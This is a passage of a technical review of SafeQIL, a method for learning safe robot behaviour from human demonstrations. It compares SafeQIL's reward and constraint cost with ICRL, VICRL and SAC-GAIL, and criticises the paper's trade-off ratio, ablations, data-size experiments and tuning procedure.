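| SafeQIL | 5.27 ± 1.85, 34.22 ± 2.71 | 27.06 ± 4.10, 29.28 ± 8.41 | −3.81 ± 3.05, 70.11 ± 72.96 | −0.62 ± 0.65, 57.20 ± 30.02 |
| ICRL, short | 23.21 ± 1.28, 62.60 ± 9.87 | 28.36 ± 17.37, 177.88 ± 6.70 | 0.31 ± 2.23, 222.01 ± 173.61 | 0.00 ± 1.73, 203.10 ± 37.24 |
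| ICRL, long | −0.50 ± 4.93, 42.80 ± 35.43 | 8.21 ± 17.07, 34.07 ± 16.74 | −15.83 ± 12.98, 145.94 ± 23.54 | 1.15 ± 0.49, 178.81 ± 60.69 |
| VICRL | 21.87 ± 1.20, 62.97 ± 10.81 | 26.29 ± 0.69, 5.49 ± 0.81 | −14.12 ± 10.83, 34.65 ± 23.36 | −9.05 ± 8.58, 55.80 ± 71.45 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.17 ± 1.65, 44.80 ± 18.60 | 11.89 ± 9.55, 33.95 ± 28.02 | 0.14 ± 4.72, 98.15 ± 81.54 | 0.76 ± 0.92, 87.97 ± 10.57 |

The human incurred no cost on any task. VICRL came closest on PointCircle2, where it earned slightly more than the human's reward of 24.28 at a cost of 5.49. On PointGoal1, SafeQIL had the lowest cost but earned less than half the human's reward of 11.39. VICRL and the short version of ICRL seem to have barely learned a constraint there. Both build on PPO, which earned a reward of 24 to 27 at a cost of 57 to 61 without a constraint.

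The gap is widest on the Car tasks. On CarButton1, the human earned 14.11, but no trained agent averaged more than 0.31. On CarPush2, the human earned 7.46 and the best agent earned 1.15.

Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL consistently incurs less cost than ICRL and VICRL. Their results support this for both ICRL configurations but not for VICRL, which has a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. Of those three differences, only the one on PointCircle2 is large compared with the spread between agents. On CarPush2, the averages differ by 1.4, while VICRL's standard deviation is 71. SafeQIL is clearly safer on PointGoal1, so neither method is consistently safer than the other. VICRL also makes a poor trade-off on the Car tasks, where its costs are low but its rewards are far below zero.

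They also describe SafeQIL as the only method on PointGoal1 that reduced SAC's cost while earning a positive reward. SAC-GAIL also did both and earned a higher reward than SafeQIL, although its cost reduction, from 49.15 to 44.80, is well within its spread.

### The trade-off ratio

To choose a winner on each task, Papadopoulos and Vouros compare the percentage of cost that an agent removes with the percentage of reward that it loses, both relative to SAC trained on reward alone:

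$$\rho=\frac{\Delta C}{\Delta R},\qquad \Delta C=100\cdot\frac{C_{\text{SAC}}-C}{C_{\text{SAC}}},\qquad \Delta R=100\cdot\frac{R_{\text{SAC}}-R}{R_{\text{SAC}}}.$$

$C$ and $R$ are the agent's average cost and reward. On PointGoal1, SafeQIL's cost is 30.4 per cent lower than SAC's and its reward is 80.8 per cent lower, so its trade-off ratio is 0.38. An agent with a higher cost than SAC gets no ratio.

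The pessimistic ratio uses each average cost plus one standard deviation and each average reward minus one standard deviation, for both SAC and the agent. On PointGoal1, SafeQIL's cost becomes 36.93 and its reward 3.42, which gives a ratio of 0.32. On CarButton1, SAC-GAIL has a higher ordinary ratio than SafeQIL, 0.68 against 0.64, but SafeQIL wins because its pessimistic ratio is higher.

Each entry below gives the ordinary ratio, then the pessimistic one. The last two rows were calculated for this report, one for the human from the published averages and the other for a robot that stands still, with no reward and no cost. The human has no pessimistic ratio here because there are no training runs to vary.

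| Agent | PointGoal1 | PointCircle2 | CarButton1 | CarPush2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 0.38, 0.32 | 1.71, 1.50 | 0.64, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.37 |
| ICRL, short | none | 1.06, 0.66 | 0.26, none | 0.17, 0.06 |
| ICRL, long | 0.13, none | 1.06, 0.76 | 0.28, 0.17 | 1.16, 0.23 |
| VICRL | none | 1.78, 1.76 | 0.51, 0.32 | 0.11, 0.04 |
| SAC-GAIL | 0.12, none | 1.14, 0.88 | 0.68, 0.34 | 1.30, 0.58 |
| Human | 1.71 | 1.70 | 3.62 | −0.25 |
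| Standing still | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

On PointCircle2 the human removes all of SAC's cost and loses 58.7 per cent of its reward, a ratio of 1.70. SafeQIL and VICRL have higher ratios, although both left the permitted area. The courier's routes show why. Compared with the fast route, the middle route removes 75 per cent of the cost and loses 30 per cent of the reward, a ratio of 2.5. The ring road removes all of the cost and loses 50 per cent of the reward, a ratio of 2. Removing the last unit of cost loses the most reward, so a courier who removes it gets a lower ratio, even if the rule allows no cost.

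The ratio also doesn't depend on how much cost an agent removes in total. If the human drove one PointCircle2 episode in a hundred and SAC drove the rest, the average cost would be 388 instead of 392, but $\Delta C$ and $\Delta R$ would shrink by the same factor, so the ratio would still be 1.70.

On CarPush2 the human earns more reward than SAC, so $\Delta R$ is negative and the ratio is −0.25. The human therefore ranks below every trained agent despite having a higher reward and a lower cost than all of them.

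### A robot that does nothing

A robot that stands still loses all of SAC's reward and cost, so its ratio is 1. It beats every trained method on PointGoal1 and CarButton1, and also on CarPush2 by the pessimistic ratio. A moving gremlin could bump into the robot on CarButton1, but the robot would still have the highest ordinary ratio on that task as long as its average cost stayed below about 97.

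A ratio of 1 is a useful dividing line, because a ratio below it means that

$$\frac{R}{R_{\text{SAC}}}<\frac{C}{C_{\text{SAC}}}.$$

An agent on the wrong side of this line does worse than a random choice between SAC and standing still. On PointGoal1, for example, a robot could run SAC in 70 per cent of episodes and stand still in the rest. Its average cost would match SafeQIL's, at about 34, but its reward would be about 19 instead of 5.27. This mixture needs no demonstrations, but nobody should deploy it, because SAC would still drive through hazards in most episodes. If standing still has zero constraint cost, the same objection applies to every trained method on PointGoal1 and CarButton1, and to three of the five on CarPush2. All five methods pass on PointCircle2.

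The ratios also depend on using SAC as the reference. ICRL and VICRL build on PPO, so PPO would be an equally natural choice. On PointCircle2, PPO with VICRL's settings earned a reward of 32.57 at a cost of 408.74. Relative to that agent, SafeQIL's ratio is 5.49 and VICRL's is 5.12, which reverses their order relative to SAC.

SAC earned a reward of only 1.50 on CarPush2, so one unit of reward is 67 per cent of the reference, compared with less than 2 per cent on PointCircle2. Small differences in reward therefore outweigh large differences in cost. When Papadopoulos and Vouros trained SAC-GAIL on eight times as many recordings, its reward rose from 0.76 to 1.07, but its cost also rose, from 87.97 to 124.97. Its ratio improved from 1.30 to 1.71, which they describe as a recovery.

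### Measures anchored on the human

The human's scores are a better reference than SAC's because they show that a robot can earn that much reward without any cost. An agent can be compared with the human by its reward as a percentage of the human's and its cost in excess of the human's. On PointGoal1, SafeQIL earns 46 per cent of the human's reward with an excess cost of 34.22. The human had no cost, so the excess is equal to the agent's cost.

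| Method | PointGoal1 | PointCircle2 | CarButton1 | CarPush2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 46% | 111% | −27% | −8% |
| ICRL, short | 204% | 117% | 2% | 0% |
| ICRL, long | −4% | 34% | −112% | 15% |
| VICRL | 192% | 108% | −100% | −121% |
| SAC-GAIL | 63% | 49% | 1% | 10% |

On these two numbers, the human scores 100 per cent and zero on every task, and a robot that stands still scores 0 per cent. The numbers don't always show which agent is better. On PointGoal1, SAC-GAIL earns more reward than SafeQIL but has a higher cost, so the ranking depends on which matters more. The percentage also doesn't show how well the human did. This human was still improving, so a safe robot could earn more than 100 per cent. A more cautious human would earn less reward, which would raise every agent's percentage.

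Another option is to fix a cost limit and compare rewards only among the agents that meet it. Researchers who train agents from fixed sets of recordings usually do this. For example, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) counts a policy as safe on Safety-Gymnasium tasks if its average cost is at most 10. Of the 20 combinations of method and task in the SafeQIL study, only VICRL on PointCircle2 meets that limit. No others meet the looser limit of 25 that Ji and colleagues use.

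Whether an agent meets a fixed cost limit doesn't show how far it is from that limit. With a limit of 25, agents with costs of 26 and 222 both fail, while an agent that uses the whole allowance passes, as the human does. The reward must be reported alongside the verdict because an agent can also pass by doing nothing. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) describes the safety of one established method, CPQ, as "largely degenerate" because its reward collapsed on three of the four tasks where it met the limit.

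Someone who cares about strict safety may prefer to measure the share of episodes that contain any violation. The human committed no violations in any of the 40 episodes of each task. Papadopoulos and Vouros do not report this share for the trained agents, and it is hard to infer from the average cost. If each step has a cost of at most 1, an episode of 1,000 steps has a cost of at most 1,000. SafeQIL's average of 34.22 on PointGoal1 could then mean violations in anywhere from 3.4 per cent of episodes to all of them. The share also doesn't reflect severity, because a robot that touches a hazard for one step counts the same as one that stays in it.

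### Agents that see the cost

Part of the gap between the agents and the human may come from the difficulty of the tasks rather than the hidden cost. Papadopoulos and Vouros trained no agent with the true costs, but studies of learning from fixed recordings give a rough comparison because their agents do have cost information. Those agents don't practise, however, and they learn from recordings of trained algorithms instead of a person.

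These studies rescale reward so that the lowest return in the recordings is 0 and the highest is 1. They divide cost by the limit, so a cost of up to 1 is acceptable. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes behavioural cloning on only the safe recordings. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) presents a method that accounts for the remaining cost budget.

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists both raw and rescaled rewards for agents on the same four tasks. Two such pairs determine a straight line that converts raw rewards to rescaled ones. The human's values below are estimates from those lines and assume that all the studies used the same reward settings.

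| Task | Cloning safe recordings: reward, cost | *Beyond Hard Constraints*: reward, cost | Human's reward, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.43, 0.54 | 0.56, 0.70 | 0.4 |
| PointCircle2 | 0.48, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.74 | 0.1 |
| CarButton1 | 0.07, 0.85 | −0.06, 0.34 | 0.3 |
| CarPush2 | 0.05, 0.45 | 0.05, 0.52 | 0.5 |

On the Point tasks, both methods meet the limit on average and earn at least about as much as the human. SafeQIL's reward on PointGoal1 would be about 0.2 on this scale. The missing cost signal is therefore a plausible reason for SafeQIL's low reward there, especially since Liu and colleagues' agents, which received the cost signal during training, also earned far more than the human while incurring a cost of 3.

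On the Car tasks, by contrast, both methods earn almost nothing, though they again meet the limit. The human earns a good deal with zero cost. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports three more methods on CarButton1, with costs between 0.04 and 0.14 and rewards between −0.02 and −0.01. In the 2023 benchmark, cloning the safe recordings was the only one of six cost-aware methods to meet the limit on either Car task. So the Car tasks would probably have been hard for SafeQIL even with the true costs.

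The success of cloning also points to a gap in the SafeQIL study, which did not test it. Cloning the 40 human recordings would have been the easiest baseline to run, and it needs no cost signal because all the recordings are safe. Comparing the two would show whether SafeQIL's use of reward and practice improves on plain copying.

### Removing parts of SafeQIL

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested which parts of SafeQIL matter by changing or removing one at a time on PointGoal1. SafeQIL's critic learns from the ordinary SAC loss, a penalty for unfamiliar states, a ceiling on the value of such states, and a loss on the recorded steps. The ratios for the six variants are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

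| Version | Reward | Cost | Ratio | Pessimistic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeQIL | 5.27 ± 1.85 | 34.22 ± 2.71 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| No penalty | 1.07 ± 0.91 | 44.99 ± 4.95 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| No ceiling | 4.34 ± 4.41 | 29.02 ± 14.03 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Ceiling not matched to similar states | 3.74 ± 2.52 | 30.25 ± 19.10 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Value forced to equal the ceiling | −10.62 ± 7.81 | 15.47 ± 8.67 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
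| No loss on recorded steps | −3.71 ± 1.00 | 8.41 ± 3.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| No SAC loss | 2.67 ± 1.78 | 15.42 ± 13.81 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The evidence is strongest for the penalty, since without it the agent earns less reward at a higher constraint cost. Removing the ceiling lowers the average constraint cost a little but raises the standard deviation from 2.71 to 14.03. This suggests that the ceiling improves stability, although three agents are a small sample for judging spread.

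Five of the six variants score higher than full SafeQIL on Papadopoulos and Vouros's own ratio, and two of those five also have higher pessimistic ratios, although Papadopoulos and Vouros say that the full version has the most effective balance of reward and cost. These results are better evidence against the ratio than against SafeQIL, because the variant without the loss on recorded steps has a ratio of 0.73, nearly twice that of full SafeQIL, yet a robot that stands still gets more reward and a lower cost than that variant.

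The variant without the SAC loss earns about half of SafeQIL's reward at less than half of its constraint cost. A robot could get almost the same result by running full SafeQIL in half of the episodes and standing still in the rest, which would give a reward of 2.64 and a cost of 17.11. Removing the SAC loss may therefore have made the agent more passive without making it much more skilful.

### More demonstrations

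Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated the PointGoal1 and CarPush2 experiments with two, four and eight times the original 40 recorded episodes. Most methods got worse by most measures, although more recordings ought to help a learner that relies on them. SafeQIL's results were as follows.

| Recordings | PointGoal1: reward, cost | Ratio, pessimistic ratio | CarPush2: reward, cost | Ratio, pessimistic ratio |
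|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.27, 34.22 | 0.38, 0.32 | −0.62, 57.20 | 0.54, 0.37 |
| 80 | 3.17, 29.50 | 0.45, 0.25 | −3.38, 58.10 | 0.23, 0.14 |
| 160 | 11.30, 34.14 | 0.52, 0.19 | −2.63, 100.13 | 0.21, 0.12 |
| 320 | 6.64, 43.91 | 0.14, none | −1.67, 77.28 | 0.32, 0.20 |

On PointGoal1, the ordinary ratio rises as the number of recordings grows to 160, while the pessimistic one falls. With 160 recordings, SafeQIL earns more than twice as much reward as with 40, at the same average cost, and reaches 96 per cent of the human's average reward in those recordings. The pessimistic ratio falls because the standard deviation of the cost grows from 2.71 to 10.66, but a standard deviation from three agents may be too unreliable to show that SafeQIL got worse. At 320 recordings, the average cost rises too, and the pessimistic cost slightly exceeds SAC's.

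Papadopoulos and Vouros suggest that the human's strategy changed over time. They collected the extra recordings in later sessions, over several days, and the human may have steered differently around the same obstacles. If so, a policy that takes only the current state as input has to learn from different actions in nearly identical situations. They propose recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier steps and could help the agent recognise which strategy a recording follows.

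The human's behaviour changed over time. On CarPush2 each added batch of recordings raised the average reward, while on PointGoal1 the average stayed flat at 80 recordings and rose only after that. This makes drift plausible, but later recordings from a better driver could just as well have helped the agent as conflicted with earlier ones. SafeQIL should also be less sensitive to conflicting actions than a method that copies them, since its discriminator uses only states. Conflicts can still affect the ceiling, which uses the value of a single recorded step and can jump if two similar recorded states belong to different strategies.

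Earlier results from the same researchers give some reason to doubt this. In the marble game on which they tested SCOPIL, the demonstrator deliberately passed an obstacle sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other, and SCOPIL averaged only one violation in 40 games. That game was much simpler, with nine possible actions, so the result doesn't rule out trouble on a robot with continuous controls.

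A more serious problem is that Papadopoulos and Vouros retuned the methods for each data size, so the amount of data was not the only thing that changed. For example, they used four different values of VICRL's regularisation weight on each task, and VICRL's constraint cost varied more closely with that weight than with the number of recordings.

| VICRL's weight | CarPush2: recordings, cost | PointGoal1: recordings, cost |
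|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40, 55.80 | 80, 32.99 |
| 0.2 | 320, 97.10 | 320, 54.76 |
| 0.4 | 160, 145.74 | not used |
| 0.6 | 80, 195.57 | 40, 62.97 |
| 0.7 | not used | 160, 62.90 |

One would expect this pattern if a larger weight makes VICRL forbid less. Tuning may therefore explain part of what looks like an effect of data size. SafeQIL's most sensitive setting also fell a hundredfold on PointGoal1, from 0.05 with 80 recordings to 0.0005 with 160. Its networks had only two layers of 32 units each, which may be too few to fit a larger and more varied set of recordings.

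A direct test of drift would train two groups of agents with the same settings, one on 40 episodes from a single session and the other on 40 episodes spread over all the sessions. If drift is the cause, the second group should do worse.

### Tuning on the hidden cost

A wider objection is that the same tuning relied on the costs that are hidden from the learner. Papadopoulos and Vouros tried six values of SafeQIL's key setting, six for SAC-GAIL and eight for each constraint-inference method. The results therefore show what these methods can do when someone measures the violations of several trained versions and keeps the best one, and a designer who cannot measure violations should expect worse results.

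Choosing the best of several noisy results also makes the chosen one look better than it is. If six settings are equally good and each measured cost has a random error with a standard deviation of 8, the lowest of the six will on average be about 10 below the true cost. Testing the chosen setting on newly trained agents would remove this bias, but Papadopoulos and Vouros do not mention doing so. Tuning to the ratio may have done further harm on the Car tasks, where a setting that makes the robot passive can get a better ratio than one that makes it attempt the task.

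Three agents per method are too few for most of these comparisons. SafeQIL's cost on CarButton1, 70.11 ± 72.96, could come from two agents with a cost of about 28 and a third with 154. The pessimistic ratio penalises such spreads, but three agents give only a rough estimate of them. If costs are normally distributed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to six times it. The pessimistic ratio also ignores variation between episodes, so a method would look stable if each of its three agents caused one serious collision every forty episodes.

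No independent group appears to have published a replication or reply. Papadopoulos and Vouros have released their code and the human recordings, so another group could train more agents per method, add the missing baselines and count the episodes with violations.
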